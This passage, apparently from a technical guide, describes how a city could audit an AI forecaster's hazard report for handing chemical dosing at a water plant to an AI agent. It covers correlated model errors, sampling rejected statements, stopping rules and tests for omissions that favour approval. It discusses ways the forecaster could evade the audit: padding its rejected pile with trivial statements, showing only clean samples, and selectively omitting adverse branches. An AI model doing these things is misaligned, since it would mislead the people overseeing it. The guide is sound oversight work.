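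One version of GPT-4o named 702 theorems out of an estimated total of 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more theorems (868) but had a lower estimated total (1,064). The models kept repeating famous theorems, such as Pythagoras's. Li and colleagues conclude that language models typically express only 20 to 50 per cent of their knowledge, though the share ranged from 19 to 84 per cent across nine models in the theorem test.

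The figures for unsaid knowledge are less reliable than they look. In validation tests, KnowSum accurately predicted what a hidden part of the data contained, but that part was at most three times as large as the part it used, and the main results extrapolate by a factor of 100. Clearer prompts that asked for more theorems at a time also raised the estimated totals, so KnowSum estimates what a model would eventually say in response to a particular prompt. It would not count a theorem that the model knew but had learned never to name.

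Li and colleagues limit their method to knowledge that people can count and verify. They leave other knowledge, which would include a forecaster's branches, as an open problem. Their finding still gives the city a reason to pay for more runs, because a short list of branches from a forecaster is weak evidence that it could produce no others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the Good-Turing idea to a model's training data instead of its output. It considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result concerns false statements, not omissions, and later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Still,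 the result suggests that a forecaster's memory is a poor source for obscure accidents described in only one document, so the forecaster should look them up in a database.

### How alike AI searchers are

If the city uses a second AI model from another company, it will want to know how independent the two models are. None of the studies covered here measured this for hazard searches, but several measured how similar models are on other tasks.

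*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against a third for random guessing. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore give the city two very similar searches.

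Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this likeness into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

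independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. However many judges with this correlation someone added, the total could not pass 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt or raising the randomness setting made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

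Pairing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Their formula explains why. If two checkers make errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases where both go wrong is

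p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on how good the checkers are, so a more independent partner that makes more mistakes may be no improvement.

The same formula applies to two searches that miss branches, and it shows how much the city's estimate depends on independence. The table shows how many branches must exist for each value of ρ, using the counts from the first example (40 found by one search, 30 by the other and 24 by both).

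| Correlation between the two searches' misses | Branches that exist | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 59 | 13 |
| 0.36 | 66 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 42 |

The two middle values come from a task quite unlike searching for hazards, so the city can't use them to correct its estimate. But they show that a moderate correlation, which the city can't detect from the counts, could at least triple the number of missing branches.

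With three or more searchers, even a correct figure for every pair would not be enough to estimate how many branches they all missed. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs can't determine how often all the models fail together. An invented case with four branches and three searchers, A, B and C, shows why.

| Branch | First case: missed by | Second case: missed by |
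|---|---|---|
| Lead | A and B | A, B and C |
| Chlorine leak | A and C | A |
| Power cut | B and C | B |
| Flood | Nobody | C |

In both cases, each searcher misses two branches and each pair shares one miss, so the correlations are identical. But in the first case at least one searcher finds each branch, while in the second nobody finds lead. Chen also compared 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, whereas a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. That result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

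The study closest to a forecaster's work is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which used open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Across 100 requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent. Random pairs of answers scored 10 to 20 per cent, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not a matched comparison, because the random pairs were not answers to the same request. Two lists of hazards at a water plant would also score as similar because they share a subject, even if only one mentioned lead. For the city, the metaphors are better evidence than the percentages because they show that many models produced the same few ideas.

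The correlation between models' errors reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is weak evidence that the models share blind spots. Three older models gave probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models work like one oracle with some noise. However, each error is a probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which pushes the correlation up. If half the questions turned out "yes" and two people chose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8.

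### Choosing the mix of searchers

However alike the searchers are, the city should combine their lists rather than take a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, and in an exam nobody knows which answer to trust. In a hazard search, though, the water engineer can check a branch that only one searcher found and that a vote would have deleted.

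The city can use its known-branch list to choose a second model. The original report missed nine of the list's 30 branches. A candidate that finds six of those nine is more useful than one that finds all 21 branches the report already has, even if the first scores lower overall. This fits Chen's conclusion that the gains come from models that fail on different questions.

Kohli's results suggest that rewording a prompt does not produce a separate search. Using a different method might, although none of these studies tested that. For example, one searcher could fill in the protocol's table from the plant drawings, another could start from accident records, and a third could work backwards from the people who drink the water to what might harm them.

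People are probably the most useful addition. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is rough because it comes from drawing answers at random from a pool instead of following real individuals. But people can share the models' blind spots, since models learn from what people write. Before ChatGPT existed, a human forecasting community's errors already varied by topic in much the same way as those of Spiro's three models, though he could compare only five topics.

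For the water plant, a reasonable mix would be the forecaster's five runs, another company's model working through the table, and three or four people with different jobs, such as a pipe fitter, a school nurse and a chemist. They should work alone and hand in their lists before anyone compares them. The city can then combine the lists, recalculate the estimates and publish the result as a minimum, such as "46 branches found, and probably at least 55 in all".

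## Sampling what the forecaster considered and rejected

Some of the branches missing from every list may still be in the search log, among the 6,000 statements the forecaster rejected. The city found "agent reduces phosphate dose" there only because it searched for a term from the protocol's table. To find a wrongly rejected statement that no table or list points to, somebody has to read the rejected statements. If there are too many to read, the city can read a random sample and work out how many mistakes the rest could contain. Lawyers and systematic reviewers use the same check on documents they left unread.

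### Reading from the top and stopping early

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for the ones relevant to the case. Technology-assisted review reduces how many they have to read. A lawyer marks a few hundred documents as relevant or not, and software learns from the marks to rank the unread documents from most to least likely to be relevant. The lawyer then works down from the top, and the software ranks the rest again after every few hundred documents. Most of the relevant documents turn up early, so the lawyer eventually stops and leaves the bottom of the ranking unread. Systematic reviewers screen the abstracts of studies in the same way.

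Reviewers often don't explain why they stopped reading records when they did. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. The reviewers gave no stopping rule in 57 of them, and they discussed the bias or other limits this might bring in only seven.

Reviewers can check a decision to stop reading by drawing a random sample from the unread documents and counting how many are relevant. Lawyers call the relevant share of the unread documents elusion. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that studying the documents already selected can't replace this sample. Two collections can match exactly in the part people have read even if the unread documents are all irrelevant in one and all relevant in the other, so nothing people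 have read can rule out the bad case. Likewise, the city could check the report's 40 branches for a month and learn nothing about the 6,000 rejections.

### Three hundred statements and no mistakes

Suppose the city picks 300 of the 6,000 rejected statements at random and gives them to the water engineer. A statement counts as relevant if the protocol required the forecaster to report it and no branch in the report covers it. The engineer finds none. (The plant's figures are still invented.)

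If a share q of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 statements and missing every relevant one would be about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

So up to about 1 per cent of the pile, or 60 statements, could be relevant. An exact calculation for a pile of this size gives 58. If the engineer had found one relevant statement, the upper limit would have been about 94 statements, and with two it would have been about 125.

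The required sample grows quickly as the bound gets tighter. The figures in the table come from a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari and apply if the engineer again finds nothing relevant.

| To be 95% confident that fewer than this many relevant statements exist | Statements to read, of 6,000 |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 290 |
| 30 | about 570 |
| 10 | about 1,550 |
| 5 | about 2,700 |
| 1 | 5,700 |

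Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no other method of choosing what to read can do much better, unless the auditor assumes something about where the relevant items are. The city would have to read nearly all of the pile to show that it contains no mistakes. The pile contains at least one, the line about phosphate, and a sample of 300 had only a 5 per cent chance of including it.

The bound also depends on the engineer recognising relevant statements. Anyone who doesn't know what the phosphate is for could easily miss "Agent reduces phosphate dose". If the engineer would notice only 80 per cent of relevant statements, the city has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 60 to 75. The city could measure this percentage by mixing some statements it knows to be relevant into the sample, then leaving them out of the count.

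Sixty missing statements could affect recall a little or a lot, because the forecaster often wrote the same idea several times. Each branch of the report combined 12 or 13 statements on average.

| If the 60 statements are | Branches missing | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 60 different branches | 60 | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Branches restated as often as those in the report | about 5 | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% |
| One branch, restated 60 times | 1 | 40 ÷ 41 = 98% |

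All three figures leave out any branch that the forecaster never proposed, so actual recall could be lower still.

### Missing statements and missing branches

Lawyers argue about the same difference between finding every item and finding all the content. If a search finds 80 per cent of the relevant documents, the other side may demand more searching in case it missed something. Roitblat (2020), in *FOMO*, replies that the parties to a lawsuit need the information in the documents, not the documents themselves. Several documents usually contain the same information, so a search can miss a fifth of the relevant documents and still find every topic.

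Roitblat supports this with a simple model. Suppose a search has found 100,000 relevant documents and missed 25,000. If a topic appears in none of the 100,000, the 95 per cent upper bound on its frequency is about one document in 33,000. A topic with that frequency has a 53 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in the 25,000 missed documents. Roitblat multiplies this by the 5 per cent chance that the search would miss such a topic and gets 2.63 per cent, which he treats as the upper limit on the chance that further searching would find a new topic.

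The 2.63 per cent is not a maximum, even in his own model. For a topic that occurs in a share p of relevant documents, the chance that it is absent from the found documents and present in the missed ones is

(1 − p)^100,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^25,000).

For a single topic, this chance peaks at about 8 per cent, when the topic appears in roughly one document in 112,000. The chance of missing at least one topic is higher in a case with several rare ones. If exactly one relevant document mentions a fact, a search with 80 per cent recall has a 20 per cent chance of missing it.

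Roitblat also ran two tests. In one, software sorted 1,676 short messages containing slights against minorities into 100 topics. A separate program found 81 per cent of the messages, and these included all 100 topics. Even the rarest topic had about four messages, though. If the program missed messages at random, it had only about a 0.1 per cent chance of missing all four, so the test was very unlikely to fail for any one topic. The other test used almost 12 million web pages in 64 broad categories, the rarest of which had around 17 pages. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and in 95 per cent of the shuffles the first 18.4 per cent of pages covered every category.

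These results are good evidence that a search with high recall will find every broad, often repeated topic. The lead branch is neither broad nor often repeated, and its central statement may appear only once in the log. Even a repeated statement might be missed, because Roitblat's model assumes that each copy of a topic has its own chance of being found. If a forecaster rejects every statement about phosphate because it "affects cost only", repetition doesn't help. Roitblat also tested one non-random search method and again found all 100 topics, but that method had no reason to avoid any particular topic.

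His model also leaves out how much a missing topic matters. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes deciding when to stop from the expected value of the decision that the search informs, instead of from recall. For the city, reading the other 5,700 rejections at one a minute would take 95 hours and cost, say, $9,500. Assume that the reading has a 2.63 per cent chance, Roitblat's figure, of turning up a new branch, and that the city would then prevent the harm. If the branch were a 3 per cent risk of $2 million in complaints about taste, the reading would be worth about $1,600 and the city should stop. If it were a 3 per cent risk of $50 million in damage from lead, the reading would be worth about $39,000 and the city should read all the rejections.

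### What a valid stopping rule needs

When there are too many items to read in full, someone has to decide when to stop. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee. The searcher needs a random sample of relevant items, a recall target, a confidence level and a stopping point fixed in advance.

The fixed stopping point prevents a common practice in which review teams check their estimated recall after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50 per cent. The team picks ten documents at random beforehand and stops once it has found five of them. Average recall is then only about 45 per cent, because the team always stops just after finding one of the ten, when the estimate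 is most likely to be too high.

Repeated samples from a rejected pile have a similar problem. If 1 per cent of the items the forecaster rejected were relevant, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. An operator who drew ten such samples would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with no relevant items, which it could then show the city. The city should therefore draw the sample itself, and only once. If it tells the operator which rejections were wrong and the operator corrects the report, the city needs a new sample to check the corrected version.

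Lewis and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop searching. The team draws r relevant documents at random and hides them from the people doing the search. For a recall target t, it calculates the smallest number j such that a search with recall t would find fewer than j of the r documents at least 95 per cent of the time. The search stops once it has found j of them. For a target of 80 per cent and a sample of 14, the search has to find all 14, because a search with exactly 80 per cent recall would do that only 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent, of the time. For the same target, it has to find 45 of 50 or 135 of 158. A larger sample takes more work to collect but usually lets the search stop sooner.

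The city's known-branch list has 30 branches. For a list of that size the rule requires the report to contain 28, and it contained 21. Even 28 would not have given the city a guarantee, because its list is not a random sample. Drawing a random sample requires a lot of reading when relevant items are rare. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, somebody has to read about 38,500 documents to find that many, and the forecaster's whole log has only 6,500 statements.

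A rule that takes less work, the countdown, estimates the total number of relevant items from a small sample and stops the search when it has found that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives an example with 10,000 studies, in which the reviewers read 100 at random, find five relevant ones, and estimate that there are 500 in all. But this estimate is very rough, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 11 per cent, or roughly 215 to 1,120 studies. If there are really 1,120, the reviewers stop with 45 per cent recall, and if there are 215, they never find 500 and end up reading the whole collection.

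*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods in simulations on 81 collections that people had already screened in full. One method was a statistical test from *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020), which stops the search when it can reject the hypothesis that recall is below the target. The table shows results for a 95 per cent recall target. Extra reading is the share of the records left after the target was reached that people still had to read.

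| Method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown from a random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Hidden random sample (Lewis and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Statistical test (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen) | 0% | 100% | 34% |

The countdown did about as well as a coin toss. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records, a popular rule of thumb, did worse, finding 34 per cent of the relevant records on average. The statistical test was the only method that never missed a target at any level. Repke and colleagues disclose that Müller-Hansen is a co-author of both papers. They excluded collections in which less than 1 per cent of the records were relevant, and the forecaster's rejections are probably such a collection.

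### Stopping when the answer is clear

Another approach is to stop once the evidence settles the question, whatever the recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tried this on 135 outcomes from reviews of medical tests. For each outcome, the question was whether a test was good enough, such as whether it detected more than 75 per cent of people with the disease. Their Confidence Boundary method updates the estimate after every relevant study and stops when the 95 per cent interval lies entirely above or below the threshold. Harmonic Shrinkage uses only the estimates, and stops when all of them so far lie on the same side of the threshold by a margin that narrows as studies accumulate.

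| Method | Relevant studies read: false alarms / detection | Same decision as with all the evidence: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Boundary | 31% / 42% | 97.0% / 92.6% |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 18% / 18% | 88.9% / 80.7% |
| Stop at 70% recall | 75% / 75% | 96.3% / 88.9% |

Confidence Boundary reached the right decision slightly more often than stopping at 70 per cent recall, using about half as many of the relevant studies. The 70 per cent rule also had an unfair advantage, since it used the true number of relevant studies, which a real reviewer wouldn't know. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that their methods may work poorly when there are few studies, because each new study can then change the estimate a lot.

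Missing most of the studies did little harm here because they all measured the same quantity, and the next one usually resembled the last. Branches don't average out this way, and the city can learn nothing about lead from forty well-described branches about chlorine and power cuts. The method can still help the city reject the plan. Once the city confirms a single branch bad enough to do so, it can stop searching, because further branches won't change its mind. But it can't stop early to approve the plan, since the next branch might be bad enough to reject it.

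### A pile that the forecaster made itself

All these guarantees depend on a fixed collection that existed before anyone searched it, such as a company's emails. The forecaster creates its collection as it searches, so a sample can't include a branch it never proposed. Accountants face this problem too. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, warns in an auditing standard that confirming the customer debts in a company's books can't be relied on to reveal debts missing from them.

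The forecaster can also make relevant rejections harder to find by adding trivial statements to the pile. Suppose 30 of the 6,000 rejected statements are relevant. A sample of 300 then has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the forecaster wrote and rejected another 54,000 trivial statements, that chance would fall to 14 per cent. A sample with no relevant statements would still put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the relevant share of the pile, but 1 per cent would now be 600 statements instead of 60. The city should therefore always state the bound as a number of statements, because a percentage alone would hide the padding.

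An auditor can make padding less useful by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that an auditor can divide the pile into groups, sample each at a different rate and still get a valid bound for every group. Suppose ordinary software picks out the 600 rejected statements that name a chemical, a sensor or an alarm. The engineer again reads 300 statements, 240 from this group and 60 from the other 5,400, and finds nothing relevant.

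| | One sample of 300 | 240 from the severe group, 60 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing the phosphate line | 5% | 40% |
| Relevant statements that might exist in the severe group (95% bound) | about 55 | 5 |
| Relevant statements that might exist in the rest (95% bound) | about 58 | about 260 |

It is worth learning much less about the harmless-looking majority to learn much more about the group that could poison someone. The city should form the groups from the plant drawings and a list of synonyms, so that "corrosion inhibitor" counts as a chemical. If it used the forecaster's own severity ratings, the phosphate line would go into the harmless group, because the forecaster had already decided that it affected only cost.

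To find branches that the forecaster never wrote down, which the methods above can't recover, the city can sample cells from the protocol's table. The cells are set before the search, and the forecaster can't add or remove any. The three chemicals have only 15 cells, so an expert can check them all. A plan covering a whole water network might have 1,000. If an expert analysed 59 randomly chosen cells from scratch and found no branch that the report had missed, the city could be 95 per cent confident that the report had missed branches in at most 5 per cent of the cells, or 50. That bound includes branches the forecaster never thought of, provided the expert thinks of them and they fit a cell. It doesn't include the risk that staff forget how to dose by hand, because that fits no cell.

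## Testing whether the omissions favour one conclusion

The city knows that nine of its 30 known branches are missing from the report, but not yet whether the omissions favour one decision. Random omissions would make the report less complete without favouring either decision, but if the forecaster mostly drops branches that count against handing over the dosing, the plan looks safer than it is. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem in clinical trials selective reporting.

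### Selective reporting in clinical trials

Investigators report selectively when they choose what to publish based on the results. Suppose a trial of an injection for shoulder pain finds that patients grew stronger but were in just as much pain. The investigators might publish nothing, or they might publish an article about strength that omits the pain figures.

To detect this, researchers compare each trial's protocol with its articles, ask the investigators about the unreported results, and check whether those results differ from the published ones. Most compare them by statistical significance. By convention, a difference between two treatments is significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than 5 per cent of trials.

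In *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, Dwan, Altman and colleagues (2008) reviewed 16 studies that followed groups of research projects from approval onwards. Five of the studies looked at missing outcomes. The table gives the odds that an article fully reported a significant outcome, divided by the odds for a non-significant one.

| Trials approved or funded in | Type of outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
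|---|---|---|
| Canada | Benefit | 2.7 (1.5–5) |
| Denmark | Benefit | 2.4 (1.4–4) |
| Denmark | Harm | 4.7 (1.8–12) |
| Australia | Primary | 2.2 (0.9–5.3) |

If articles fully report 80 per cent of significant outcomes, the odds are 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.4, the odds for the other outcomes are 1.67 to 1, or about 63 per cent. Significant outcomes are then about 1.3 times as likely to be fully reported, not 2.4 times. The Australian interval includes 1, so that result could be due to chance, but all four results are in the same direction.

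These figures show that investigators prefer results that stand out. They provide much less evidence about whether investigators prefer good news, because a significant result can also mean that a treatment is worse, and only one of the 16 studies took the direction of the result into account. Direction matters most to the city, because a forecaster that left out branches unfavourable to the plan could get the plan approved, while omitting dull branches would only be a nuisance.

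### Grading the damage with ROB-ME

A reviewer who knows that results are missing still has to decide whether to distrust the conclusion. *ROB-ME* (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence; Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) offers a structured way to do this. The tool grades one meta-analysis (a calculation that combines the results of several studies) at a time.

The reviewers first choose the meta-analyses that matter most for the decision and define which results belong in each. They then make a grid of studies and results, mark the gaps, and look for the reason for each one. They also consider whether whole studies might be missing because of what they found. Finally, they answer eight questions about each meta-analysis with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or "not applicable". An algorithm turns the answers into a grade of low risk, some concerns or high risk.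 At least two people should do this separately and resolve any disagreements.

The second step needs the most judgment. Page and colleagues list which gaps should arouse suspicion and which shouldn't, and several have close parallels at the water plant. It is suspicious if investigators promised separate results for heart attacks and strokes but reported only "cardiovascular events". A forecaster does much the same when it merges lead into "water falls short of quality targets". It is also suspicious if one of two outcomes normally measured together is missing, for example if the forecaster covered excess phosphate in detail but never mentioned a shortage. A broken instrument is an innocent reason for a gap, and so is a web search that failed in run 4, provided the log contains the error messages.

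*Introducing ROB-ME*, a training session by Page, Higgins and Sterne (2024), condensed the eight questions into six and answered them for a review of exercise before lung surgery. Ten trials with 617 patients suggested that exercise cut the risk of complications by 42 per cent. The last column shows the questions adapted for the city.

| Question | Lung surgery | What the city can ask |
|---|---|---|
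| Are results from known studies missing, or possibly missing, because of what they showed? | Yes, from two studies | Are known branches missing because they count against the recommendation? |
| Would including them change the overall result notably? | Probably yes | Would restoring them change the decision? |
| Might there be other studies that nobody found? | Yes. The reviewers searched no trial registers | Do separate searches suggest that more branches exist? |
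| Would those studies have measured this outcome? | Probably yes | Would those branches bear on this decision? |
| Does the pattern of results suggest that some are missing? | Probably yes | Do the omissions lean one way? |
| Do sensitivity analyses suggest bias? | No. Nobody had run any | Does the recommendation survive if the city assumes a few more bad branches? |

The grade was high risk. The last answer shows a weakness in how people may use such a form, because a "no" can mean either that a check found nothing or that nobody ran it. The city should write "no information" for that answer instead.

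The second question deserves most of the city's time. Suppose the branches in the report add up to a 4 per cent chance of serious harm over the contract, and the city would accept 5 per cent. The omitted lead branch has a probability of 3 per cent. If it is independent of the others, restoring it raises the total to 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 7 per cent, and the city should refuse the plan. A report can therefore get the worst grade because of one omission, even if the other eight are harmless.

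ROB-ME's grades rest on expert judgment. Twelve systematic reviewers commented on a draft, six of them after trying it on their own work. All twelve liked it, which is evidence that the tool is usable but not that its grades are right. *ROB-MEN* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) extends the tool to comparisons of many treatments at once, and its verdicts on each pair of treatments name a direction, as in "suspected bias favouring" one of them. The city should do the same, because "high risk, favouring approval" would be more informative to a councillor than "high risk".

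### Why a funnel plot does not carry over

For the fifth question, about the pattern of results, reviewers usually turn to a funnel plot. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a scatter plot with one dot per study. A dot's horizontal position is the study's estimate of the treatment's effect. Its height usually depends on the standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance, with the most precise studies at the top. Large studies cluster near the same value and small ones scatter widely below them, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If investigators left small, disappointing studies unpublished, one of the bottom corners is empty.

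An empty corner of the funnel plot can have causes other than missing studies. A Cochrane training presentation lists chance, artefacts, and real differences between small and large studies, including poor methods that inflate the effects in small ones. Chiocchia and colleagues consider the plot only for comparisons with at least ten studies.

A funnel plot would not work for the city's 40 branches. A funnel forms only because every study estimates the same quantity, whereas the forecaster's 3 per cent for one branch and 0.1 per cent for another are estimates of different quantities. The forecaster's estimates also lack known standard errors, which a trial can calculate from its number of patients and how much they varied. Somebody could still plot the branches, for example with the number of supporting statements against probability, but nobody knows what shape a complete tree would make,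 so a gap in the plot would not be evidence of an omission.

### Comparing the omission rates

The city can instead compare how often the report omits known branches that are adverse to its recommendation with how often it omits known branches that are not. (The figures are invented, as before.) Suppose the report recommends handing over the dosing. A branch is adverse if its outcome would be more likely or worse with the agent in charge than with the present staff. The lead branch is adverse because the staff, unlike the agent, have no cost target to tempt them. A power cut that stops every pump is not adverse if it would do the same damage under either. A branch in which the agent notices a drifting sensor at 3 a.m., when the plant is empty, is not adverse either.

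Somebody has to attach these labels before anyone knows which branches are missing, because a person who already knows that the shared-fuse branch is missing will more easily see how it counts against the agent. Reviewers face the same temptation when they choose among a trial's several results. *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results* (Page, Bero and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned study of whether they choose according to what the results show. The city can avoid the problem by labelling each branch "worse with the agent", "worse with the staff" or "no difference" when it writes the list, before the first run. If the forecaster then recommends keeping the staff, the branches labelled "worse with the staff" are the adverse ones.

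At the water plant, ten of the 30 known branches are adverse.

| | Missing | In the report | All | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse branches | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Other branches | 3 | 17 | 20 | 15% |
| **All** | **9** | **21** | **30** | **30%** |

The odds that an adverse branch is missing are 6 to 4, and the odds for a branch that is not adverse are 3 to 17. The odds ratio is (6 × 17)/(4 × 3), or 8.5.

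Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the labels had nothing to do with the omissions. In that case, the nine missing branches would be like nine drawn blindly from the 30, and the chance that exactly k of them were adverse would be

C(10, k) × C(20, 9 − k) ÷ C(30, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On average, three would be adverse. The chance of six or more is 0.018. A draw with no adverse branches at all would be even less likely than a draw with exactly six, and it has a chance of 0.012. Adding the two gives a two-sided result of 0.03. The city should use the two-sided figure unless it decided beforehand to ignore the opposite bias, because a forecaster that hid the good news about the agent would mislead it too.

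A result of 0.03 is fairly good evidence that the omissions lean towards approval, but the size of the lean is very uncertain. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.5 to 50. The test can also easily miss a real bias in a list this short. If only four of the ten adverse branches had been missing, the report would still have omitted adverse branches at well over twice the rate of the others, but the two-sided result would have been 0.18. A city that gets 0.18 has learned very little and shouldn't record it as a pass.

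### When adverse branches are harder to find

A forecaster may omit adverse branches because they are difficult, regardless of what they imply about the plan. Harms peculiar to AI agents are often rarer in accident reports than burst pipes, and they may take more steps to work out. A forecaster that loses track of long chains of events would then omit more adverse branches without favouring any conclusion.

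To check this, the city can split the list into groups of similar difficulty, or strata, and compare the omission rates within each. The table shows two ways the same nine omissions could divide by length. In both, 12 branches have three or more steps and 18 have fewer.

| | Adverse branches missing | Other branches missing |
|---|---|---|
| **If length explains the pattern** | | |
| Three or more steps | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
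| Fewer steps | 0 of 2 | 0 of 16 |
| **If length does not explain it** | | |
| Three or more steps | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Fewer steps | 3 of 6 | 1 of 12 |

In the upper half, the forecaster misses three quarters of the long branches, whether adverse or not, and none of the short ones. The odds ratio of 8.5 arose only because most adverse branches were long. In the lower half, the forecaster misses adverse branches more often at both lengths. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the strata into one odds ratio. For a stratum of n branches, let a and b be the numbers of adverse branches missed and found, and c and d the corresponding numbers for the other branches. The combined ratio is the sum of ad/n over the strata divided by the sum of bc/n. This gives 1 for the upper half and 10 for the lower half.

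If the city gets the lower result, it still has to consider fame, because the forecaster did much better on published accidents than on the rest of the list. Suppose only two of the ten adverse branches are published accidents. Among the 18 less famous branches, the forecaster then missed five of the eight adverse ones and three of the ten others. Combining the two strata gives an odds ratio of about 5.6, and the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The omissions still lean the same way, but the evidence is weaker, and 30 branches are too few to split by length and fame at once.

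The city can improve the comparison by planning it when it writes the list. For every planted fact that counts against the agent, the city can plant another in the same drawings that counts in the agent's favour and takes the same number of steps to reach the conclusion. If several cities pool their lists, they can treat each city as a stratum. People who have seen neither the report nor the labels should rate the difficulty. Otherwise, a defender of the forecaster could call every missing branch difficult because it is missing.

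Even a perfect match on difficulty would not explain why the forecaster omits adverse branches. People who have left out results themselves can help show how many different reasons are possible.

### What investigators said about their own omissions

In *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials* (2011), Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues compared trials' protocols with their articles, then telephoned investigators from 59 trials to ask about the gaps. The table shows where the planned outcomes dropped out. Some trials appear in more than one row.

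| What happened to the outcome | Trials | Outcomes | Trials in which the results influenced the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed but not reported | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| Measured but not analysed | 17 | 26 | 4 |
| Never measured | 5 | 13 | None found. Investigators cited cost, difficulty and lack of time |

Almost all the bias entered after the investigators had seen the result. This suggests that the city should also sort its missing adverse branches by the stage at which the forecaster lost them. Omissions that favour one conclusion are more suspicious among branches the forecaster proposed and then rejected than among those it never proposed, because it had already done the difficult work of finding the rejected ones.

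In the 15 biased cases, investigators most often said that a result was negative and so not worth reporting. Others said the result was uninteresting, had seen too few events to report, or cited the journal's word limit. Smyth and colleagues concluded that most of the omitted outcomes had shown no significant difference between treatments, and that leaving them out makes the published literature too optimistic.

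They judged that only one of the 16 teams had left out an analysed outcome in order to mislead. That team had found an increase in harm among people who received the treatment. The investigator said they "buried" the result because colleagues thought it was probably chance and the team worried about how service providers would react.

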